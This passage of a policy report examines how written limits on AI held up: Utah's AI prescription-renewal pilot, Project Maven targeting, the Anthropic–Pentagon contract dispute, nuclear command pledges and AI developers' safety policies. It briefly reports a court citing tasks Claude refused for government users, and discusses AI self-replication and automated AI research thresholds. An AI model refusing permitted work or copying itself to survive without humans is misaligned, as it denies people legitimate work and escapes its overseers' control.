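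Doctronic must send the Office monthly reports with approval and refusal rates, complaints, a sample of cases and any harm it learns of. The agreement protects the state from claims arising from Doctronic's work, but it doesn't require Doctronic to carry insurance. The company said at launch that it had malpractice cover for the AI.

### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the pilot's first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the system recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors accepted about 66 of the 72 recommendations and wanted more information on the other six or so. A second doctor reviewed those and in most cases thought the first had been too demanding. About 70 of the 72 recommendations, or 97%, were accepted by at least one doctor.

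The 97% figure is limited evidence of agreement, because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned. Nobody rechecked the cases the first had accepted, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. If the state measured agreement in the same way in both pilots, neither 91% nor 97% would meet the 98% it requires in the psychiatric pilot. The Office has started an independent evaluation.

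The doctors thought that about nine of the 28 referrals were overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so may well be right, since a needless referral can delay someone's medicine, but it would let the AI decide more cases without a change to the drug list or the agreement's wording. A predetermined change control plan would list the tests a retuned version had to pass. Utah's agreement allows continuous improvement and doesn't send a changed system back to the first phase.

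About three months after the launch, the Office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. An outside security test had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate attacks. The Office considered harm to typical users unlikely and said hard stops prevented the system from dispensing controlled substances. The Office and Doctronic had also agreed to collect less data at first than the contract specified, starting with safety and leaving economic and health outcomes for later. The Office therefore had no robust evidence of benefits.

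### Objections from doctors and pharmacists

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot. According to Fierce Healthcare, the board had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) reminded the board that its role was advisory and argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal.

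That was a fair answer about the current phase, but the main worry was about the later ones. The American College of Physicians objected to any plan to let an AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time. It also argued that agreement rates alone don't show that a tool is safe to use independently. A refill request can give someone a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. In Drug Topics (2026), one critic pointed out that a pharmacist, unlike the AI, can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, which treats high blood pressure.

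The state did tighten some terms. In May, the Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and adding checks for blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic. Some of these checks call for recent laboratory results, although the memo describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, later reported that the state had removed one drug but did not name it.

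The Office decided not to require access to a patient's full health record. Doctronic would have to recommend sharing the record or having a free video appointment, and write down why a patient declined. In its memo, the Office concedes that records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. But it estimates that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude many of them. It also notes that pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics already renew prescriptions with incomplete information.

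These are good reasons to be careful about a strict rule, but another of the memo's arguments will weaken over time. According to the memo, compulsory records would add modest safety, partly because a doctor reviews every renewal in the first phase. Most renewals in the third phase will have no such review, so the records will matter more. Unless the Office reconsiders the question before each phase, the first-phase reviews will have justified leaving out a safeguard that patients need later.

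### From renewals to first prescriptions

Doctronic's contract ran for 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to 12 months. A state law that took effect in May 2026, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), allows two extensions for any such agreement, so a pilot can now last three years.

In the April letter, officials assured the medical board that Doctronic's AI was "strictly prohibited" from initiating new prescriptions. Less than six months later, Utah added pilots for first-time acne prescriptions, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). These pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026).

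Starting an acne treatment differs from renewing a drug that a doctor has already chosen, because the system has to judge what the condition is and whether to treat it at all. Doctronic's results provide little evidence about how well a system can do this. The acne pilot may be safe, and its drugs may carry less risk than a blood thinner, but it needs its own evidence. Utah announced the new pilots at a news conference, so they are hardly function creep in Koops's sense, but they show how authority can grow across a programme while every company stays within its own contract. About 40 more proposals are waiting, and reviewers who only check whether each pilot obeys its terms would miss this growth.

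The newer contracts also reflect some lessons from the earlier ones. The Office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla Health, the acne company, bars terms of service that disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Doctronic's terms had stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Nolla's 12-month term begins when customers can use the product, whereas more than two months of Doctronic's term passed before its launch.

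On 24 November the Office published a draft law for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed professional decides. A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a professional reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without "meaningful review". The draft defines that term as a professional evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient. This definition would stop a company from describing a monthly sample as human review of every case. The draft would also give autonomous prescribing a permanent place in state law.

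Other states may follow. The Utah Department of Commerce noted in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* that Arizona and Texas had similar programmes and that Wyoming was preparing one. Doctronic has since talked to regulators in Arizona. *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) reported that by December states were moving quickly on such programmes while federal regulation stalled. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, told Hughes that the industry's biggest obstacle was proving that the tools work. In January 2025, David Schweikert introduced a bill in Congress that would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it.

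### Which limits anyone has tested

The rule allowing pilots a single extension is the clearest case of a limit that somebody wanted to change. The legislature changed it by passing a law, so the limit held by this report's test, although pilots can now run longer.

The rule on liability held less well. The signed agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice. The Office objected about four months after the launch, and its presentation to the board lists updated terms among the improvements. No court seems to have decided whether the old terms would have protected the company.

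Critics have pushed to shorten the drug list and got one drug removed. Pressure to lengthen it has yet to come, but Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other chief executive, hopes to add injectable drugs such as GLP-1s, which treat diabetes and obesity, once the company has shown that the system is safe. That will be a better test of the list, because both the company and many patients will want it to grow.

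The doctor's check before each renewal is also untested as a limit. It was still in place after seven months, but the contract had always required it at that stage. It will be tested if the results are disappointing and Doctronic still wants to move to the next phase. Because there is no pass mark, the Office would then have to decide what counts as good enough.

Predetermined change control plans are hard to assess in this way. A maker that wants to make an unlisted change can apply for it, and the FDA generally doesn't publish applications it turns down. If a maker misjudges whether a change is on its list, the mistake might go unnoticed until an inspection or an injury.

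### The five questions

Congress wrote the exemption for decision-support software, but the FDA can change how it enforces the device rules by issuing new guidance. In Utah, the Office's director can amend Doctronic's safety plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. Neither the legislature nor the medical board has to agree. Nolla's contract is slightly stricter because all the parties must sign an amendment.

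An authorised device keeps its approved use if nobody acts, but a Utah pilot ends unless the company asks for an extension and the Office grants it. The sections of Utah law behind these agreements also expire on 1 July 2027, so the Legislature will have to decide in its 2027 session what follows. As with US surveillance powers, supporters may use that deadline to ask for more. Federal inaction helps Doctronic, because its pilot can continue as long as the FDA does not intervene.

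The system has limits beyond the contract's wording. The software blocks renewals of controlled substances, and in the first phase a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued a renewal and can refer it to a doctor. The system also refers uncertain cases to a doctor, whereas Robodebt raised a debt in such cases.

The Office learns about problems mainly from Doctronic, though patients can complain to it directly. The harm from a bad renewal may be hard to recognise. If a patient's kidneys slowly fail on a drug that someone should have stopped, the family may blame the illness. The independent evaluation should help, especially if it tracks patients' health as well as whether doctors agree with the AI.

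A company that breaks the terms of its contract may first propose a fix, but it can then lose the state's protection and face the ordinary penalties for practising medicine without a licence. Patients can also sue the company. The state risks much less money by approving a bad pilot, because Doctronic agreed to cover any claims against the state.

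## Military AI: from sorting drone video to selecting targets

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts get through drone video. It didn't list what the software might do later, whereas Utah's contract with Doctronic listed every drug that an AI system could renew. By 2026 the US military was using the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, to find and rank targets in the war in Iran. According to the military, people still make the final decisions.

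The main written limit on weapons that choose their own targets is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which the department can change on its own. Anthropic tried to keep a further limit in its contract terms, and the Pentagon replaced the company's AI model, Claude, with competitors' models.

### How Maven grew

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work founded Project Maven with the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He argued that the military had to adopt AI much faster to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". The immediate reason was that analysts could not keep up with the video from surveillance drones. According to an official account on the Department of War's website, the software would first look for 38 classes of objects, mainly for the fight against the Islamic State.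 Breaking Defense (2017) wrote that the software was not "an AI with its finger on the launch button".

That was accurate. On the ladder of delegated authority, the software was only at the stage of viewing data. It marked a possible truck, and an analyst decided whether the truck mattered. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the technology soon reached the field and that its users praised it. Work's memo also listed better military decisions as an aim, so a later move into targeting did not contradict it.

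Google supplied some of the early technology and described its use as non-offensive. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a protest letter, and the company decided not to renew its contract. The project continued with the data analytics company Palantir, which took over soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner since, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The protest changed Google's policy for some years, as the section on AI developers' commitments explains.

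Maven then grew into a platform that combines data from many sensors to identify objects, assess threats and support decisions, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images, took over part of the project and made it a programme of record, which gave it its own long-term place in the budget. Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System* lists "joint fires and targeting workflows" among the later uses. An official at the US command for the Middle East told Bloomberg that the command used Maven in February 2024 to help find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

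Maven was by then recommending what to attack. No single public decision seems to have authorised that step, and officials mostly cited the system's popularity and funding to explain later expansions. DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) reported that the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract by $795 million in May 2025 because it expected more demand from military users. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg planned to make the whole Maven Smart System a programme of record, to give it "stable funding and resourcing". Every regional command already used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

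This is fairly close to function creep as Koops defines it, because officials presented a new kind of activity as an expansion of something that already worked. But the change was not imperceptible, because Google's employees had warned in 2018 that the work could lead to lethal uses, and newspapers covered their protest widely.

The military later added Claude to Maven. McNamee, citing The Washington Post's sources, reported that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was providing real-time targeting and ranking targets in Iran. Scientific American pointed out that Claude summarised information and could not "pull a trigger". Both accounts can be true, since a summary that puts one building at the top of a list has some influence over which building an officer attacks.

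### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

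The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government explained that the right level of human judgment can vary between weapons, settings and even the functions of one weapon, and that it need not mean manual control. A commander who understands how a weapon behaves could send it to attack enemy radars in a certain area for a certain time without anyone having to approve each strike. The directive therefore neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop".

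The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, trained operators and a legal review. A weapon must also stay within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields them. Each time, the three officials are the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries.

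Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against a sudden or massed attack. The 2023 revision also exempted weapons that protect drones and crewless vessels. For any other weapon, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

The 2023 revision also addresses gradual change by requiring a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, mission or targets come to differ substantially from those of the approved version. Like the 2022 law on medical devices, it keeps the approved version as the fixed baseline, but someone still has to decide which differences are substantial.

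Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, and a December 2024 law requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. The 2023 version of the directive was still current in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in an agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon does not routinely publish which weapons have gone through the senior review or received a waiver, so outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

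Maven can grow a great deal without triggering the review, because it is not a weapon and a person selects the target. The directive requires review only when the operator no longer has to choose, so it makes no difference whether an officer studies each recommendation for an hour or accepts it after a few seconds.

### Speed, massed attacks and nominal approval

Some attacks leave too little time for a person to approve every shot. Suppose a ship's radar detects ten missiles flying low towards it from 25 km away. At 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, they will arrive in about 37 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to check and approve each interception, the crew can respond to only three. Navies therefore use close-range guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can fire automatically while a person supervises. The targets are incoming missiles, so the risk to bystanders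 is usually smaller than in an attack on a town.

Jamming is another reason to make drones more autonomous, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot can finish an attack only if it can guide itself. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from about 10–20% to 70–80%. In many of these cases, a person chooses the target before the drone takes over.

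People also make mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they mistook for an attacking fighter, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending.

These arguments apply less well to much of Maven's work. A building on a target list will usually still be there in an hour, so the main advantage of speed is that the military can attack more targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, had roughly matched the output of a targeting team of about 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps also set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

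That may be enough to reject an obvious error, and some decisions are to dismiss a target. But Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow. A reviewer who simply trusted the software at that time would have made the results worse, though it has probably improved since.

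There is good evidence that military operators trust such systems too much. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. Patriot's designers had wanted it to cope with heavy missile attacks, but operators in Iraq faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

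In April 2024 the Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers were right, a person approved every decision to kill, but this did little to prevent errors. Approval fatigue similarly weakens people's oversight of coding agents.

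*US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (Fox News) reports the military's statement that humans make the final decisions. Humans could make the final decision on every strike without checking the AI's recommendations carefully. To judge how carefully they checked, outsiders would need to know how long reviewers spent on each recommendation, what other evidence they saw and how often they refused. The Pentagon does not seem to have published this information for Maven.

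### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

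That autumn it asked the company to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If the company refused, he would either exclude it as a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

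Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also thought AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile cities* reports that officials also said the two disputed uses were already not permitted. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction, and he objected that this would work poorly during a missile attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operational decisions beyond the usage restrictions.

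Anthropic's restrictions mattered even if the Pentagon already prohibited both uses, because the Pentagon can change its own policies. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so a use could break the directive and still be lawful, and a later secretary could repeal it. Anthropic's terms would have remained in place. Hegseth's democratic argument is serious, since voters can't remove a company's executives. But Congress has not passed a general law on autonomous weapons, so in practice "any lawful use" leaves much of the decision to the department.

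On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He then formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department ordered its products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

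Meanwhile the military kept using Claude in Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer estimated that it would take more than a month even to start replacing it there, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported. Staff had to remove each integration separately, and a replacement needed security approval before it could handle classified information.

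Two courts reached different results, partly because they applied different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

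The federal appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges were unwilling to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority pointed to tasks Claude had refused to do for government users. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

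At the May hearing, two of the judges had emphasised that AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The concern is reasonable, but it also applies to Claude's replacements. It is also close to Anthropic's own reason for not wanting Claude to control weapons.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

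By then the Pentagon had switched to other models. Michael said in September that Maven had made the change months earlier, and he praised the OpenAI and xAI models it now uses (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, Prensa Libre carried a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), though he has an obvious interest in showing that Palantir's product works with any model.

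Anthropic's terms held in the sense that the Pentagon could not get the company to remove them. There is no public evidence that the military used Claude for either forbidden purpose, although Anthropic had no way of checking. But the terms applied only to Claude. Like Google in 2018, Anthropic could decide what it would supply, and Maven continued with other suppliers.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

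The firmest limit that governments have stated concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Both governments included a sentence on this in their official accounts of the meeting, without defining control or providing a means of verification. Still, it was the first such statement China had made jointly with the United States.

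The following month Congress put a related principle into its annual defence law. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons, but it sets no penalty. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further by promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing those decisions as well as carrying them out.

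This limit is untested, because nobody in charge of American or Chinese nuclear weapons is publicly known to have wanted to cross it. But in 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster missiles might leave a president too little time to respond, and proposed an automated system that could do so. General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly opposed giving AI that role.

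The reasons for the limit are also unusually strong. Launching on a false alarm could kill millions of people, and leaders are reluctant to hand over their greatest power. Missile submarines can survive a first attack and retaliate later, which weakens the case for automating launch decisions to save time. The Soviet Union nevertheless built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership. Officers in a bunker would reportedly have made the final decision.

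A human could keep the final decision and still depend heavily on a machine. In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported a false alarm because he judged that a real attack would involve many more. A president with a few minutes to act on an AI system's assessment would have far less chance to question it. Such a system could gain influence over a launch decision, as Maven did over targeting, without breaking the promise that Biden and Xi made.

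### The five questions

The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote, as long as it informs Congress within 30 days. The Deputy Secretary can waive the directive's senior review, and Feinberg held that post when he wrote the memo expanding Maven. The nuclear policy is in a statute, so repealing it takes an act of Congress, but the understanding between Biden and Xi binds neither of their successors.

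If nobody acts, a weapon that needs the senior review can't go into service, but Maven continues because its permission has no expiry date. Becoming a programme of record also makes Maven harder to end, since officials then plan for its funding every year.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's restrictions were purely contractual, and the company could not enforce them or shut down a model the military had installed. Claude's trained refusals were a partial technical limit, but they also helped the Pentagon in court. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reported that the appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Nuclear weapons have stronger barriers, including devices that keep many of them from detonating without a code.

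Secrecy makes violations hard to discover. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and the public learned about Claude's role in Iran from unnamed sources. Congress receives reports about autonomous weapons, but these might not include a targeting system whose users approve everything it recommends.

Anthropic kept a limit and suffered the largest known penalty in the dispute. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and other suppliers will consider that before they insist on their own restrictions. An officer who knowingly orders an unlawful strike can face a court martial, but one who accepts an AI system's mistaken recommendation after a brief look may not have broken any rule.

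## AI developers' own written commitments: which were kept and which were rewritten

Anthropic could not make the Pentagon accept its usage restrictions, but it needed only its board's approval to rewrite its own safety policy. In September 2023 the company promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, and in February 2026 it withdrew that promise. By then Google and OpenAI had dropped promises about military uses, and OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a riskier system.

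Elster would call promises like these resolutions, because nothing outside the company enforces them. They still had some effect. Anthropic applied expensive safeguards when it suspected a model had reached one of its thresholds, and outsiders could compare each new policy with the old one.

### Promises about military use

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven. It promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, according to DatacenterDynamics. TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025) reports that Google also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In October 2018, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit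 its principles, though it also lacked some certifications the contract required.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the list of things it would not build from its AI principles. It now promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported. In a blog post defending the new principles, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and senior vice president James Manyika described a "global competition" for leadership in AI (Fortune, 2025) and argued that democracies should lead. Their post did not mention the deleted promises, according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025). A letter published by Senator Markey's office criticised the new wording as vague, and EPIC warned in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that it could permit military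 and surveillance uses.

In its 2018 principles, Google said it would adapt its approach as it learned, but it set out no procedure for doing so. By this report's test, the pledge did not hold, because Google removed it without plainly saying what it had removed.

OpenAI was even less transparent about a similar change. Until January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The company deleted those words in an update it presented as making the policy easier to read, and the news website The Intercept noticed two days later. The policy still prohibited using OpenAI's services to develop or use weapons. An OpenAI executive said the old ban had ruled out work many people would welcome, such as cybersecurity tools and efforts to prevent suicide among veterans.

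That is a good argument for exceptions, but OpenAI could have added them and kept the rest of the ban. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. By September 2026 Maven was using OpenAI's models. When OpenAI explained the change in 2024, it did not mention targeting, which the deleted words would have ruled out.

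### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set required safeguards for dangerous capabilities. For example, if a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect it better against theft and misuse. If Anthropic couldn't do so in time, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

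This promise always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened, though Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* calls the promise unconditional. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic added that it might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world.

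Under version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy requires it to publish safety goals and regular Risk Reports on all its deployed models.

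Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider this a broken commitment. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. But it would have had that freedom without any policy, and the 2023 promise was valuable because it limited the company's choice.

This case is hard to judge by the report's test, which counts open repeal as a success because it allows public debate first. When Congress repeals a law, for example, opponents can argue and vote before the change takes effect. Anthropic followed its own procedure, published the new text and gave its reasons, so the limit formally held until the company openly repealed it. But there was no public debate beforehand, and critics read about the end of the pause after the company had decided on it.

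### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, the company said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

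This clause is better than a silent edit because it requires OpenAI to announce the change. But OpenAI's safeguards only have to stay stronger than the rival's, so a rival with almost none would leave OpenAI a great deal of room to weaken its own. OpenAI itself would also decide whether the conditions applied, while it was losing customers to that rival.

### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

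Both companies set thresholds for AI that can do AI research, because such a system could produce more capable models faster than people can make them safe. The thresholds also concern how much authority the companies give AI in their own work. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a list of criticisms of Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the point that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks.

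Anthropic has changed how it defines this threshold several times. The version history published by Anthropic gives the main steps.

| Date | How Anthropic measured AI's ability to do AI research |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Provisional tests, using tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours |
| October 2024 | Automating entry-level research work, or dramatically speeding up AI development |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities as separate thresholds, each with its own safeguards |
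| February 2026 | Fitting two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year |
| April 2026 | The same, measured by the overall capabilities of AI and not by researchers' productivity |

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming hard and depended on more subjective judgment than it would like. Version 3.0, which used a different measure, followed two weeks later. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain the risks of its models pursuing goals of their own, and it had already begun publishing reports on those risks. This counts against reading the change as an attempt to move the line just before a model crossed it, though the timing makes that reading easy.

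The April clarification defines the threshold by overall progress rather than researcher productivity, which makes it harder to reach. AI tools could make researchers twice as productive without doubling progress, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Anthropic says it had always meant overall progress and that readers had pointed out the ambiguity.

It soon became unclear whether Anthropic had crossed even this harder threshold. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company called it plausible in the private version that it had exceeded that factor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

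No available measurement can distinguish a 1.97-fold speedup from a twofold one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If progress in that period was already faster than in 2018–2024, a further doubling would put Anthropic well past its own threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that the company had already crossed it. METR's formal *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called this only plausible for the models covered in August, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

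OpenAI sets a higher threshold for its most serious level. Under its 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if it acts as a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI promised to halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Like Anthropic, it measures against a fixed past period, so the baseline can't change.

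But the same revision weakened OpenAI's limits on autonomy in another way. The 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. In 2025 OpenAI moved self-replication and long-running autonomous work to a list of research subjects, which have no thresholds for triggering safeguards. It said these capabilities did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, which include being measurable and posing a plausible risk of severe harm. That may have been true in April 2025, but the change leaves OpenAI to decide when agents that work alone for days need a threshold again.

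### Boards, changelogs and trustees

Anthropic's policy requires its board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can appoint some of its directors. At OpenAI, executives make the decisions with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee.

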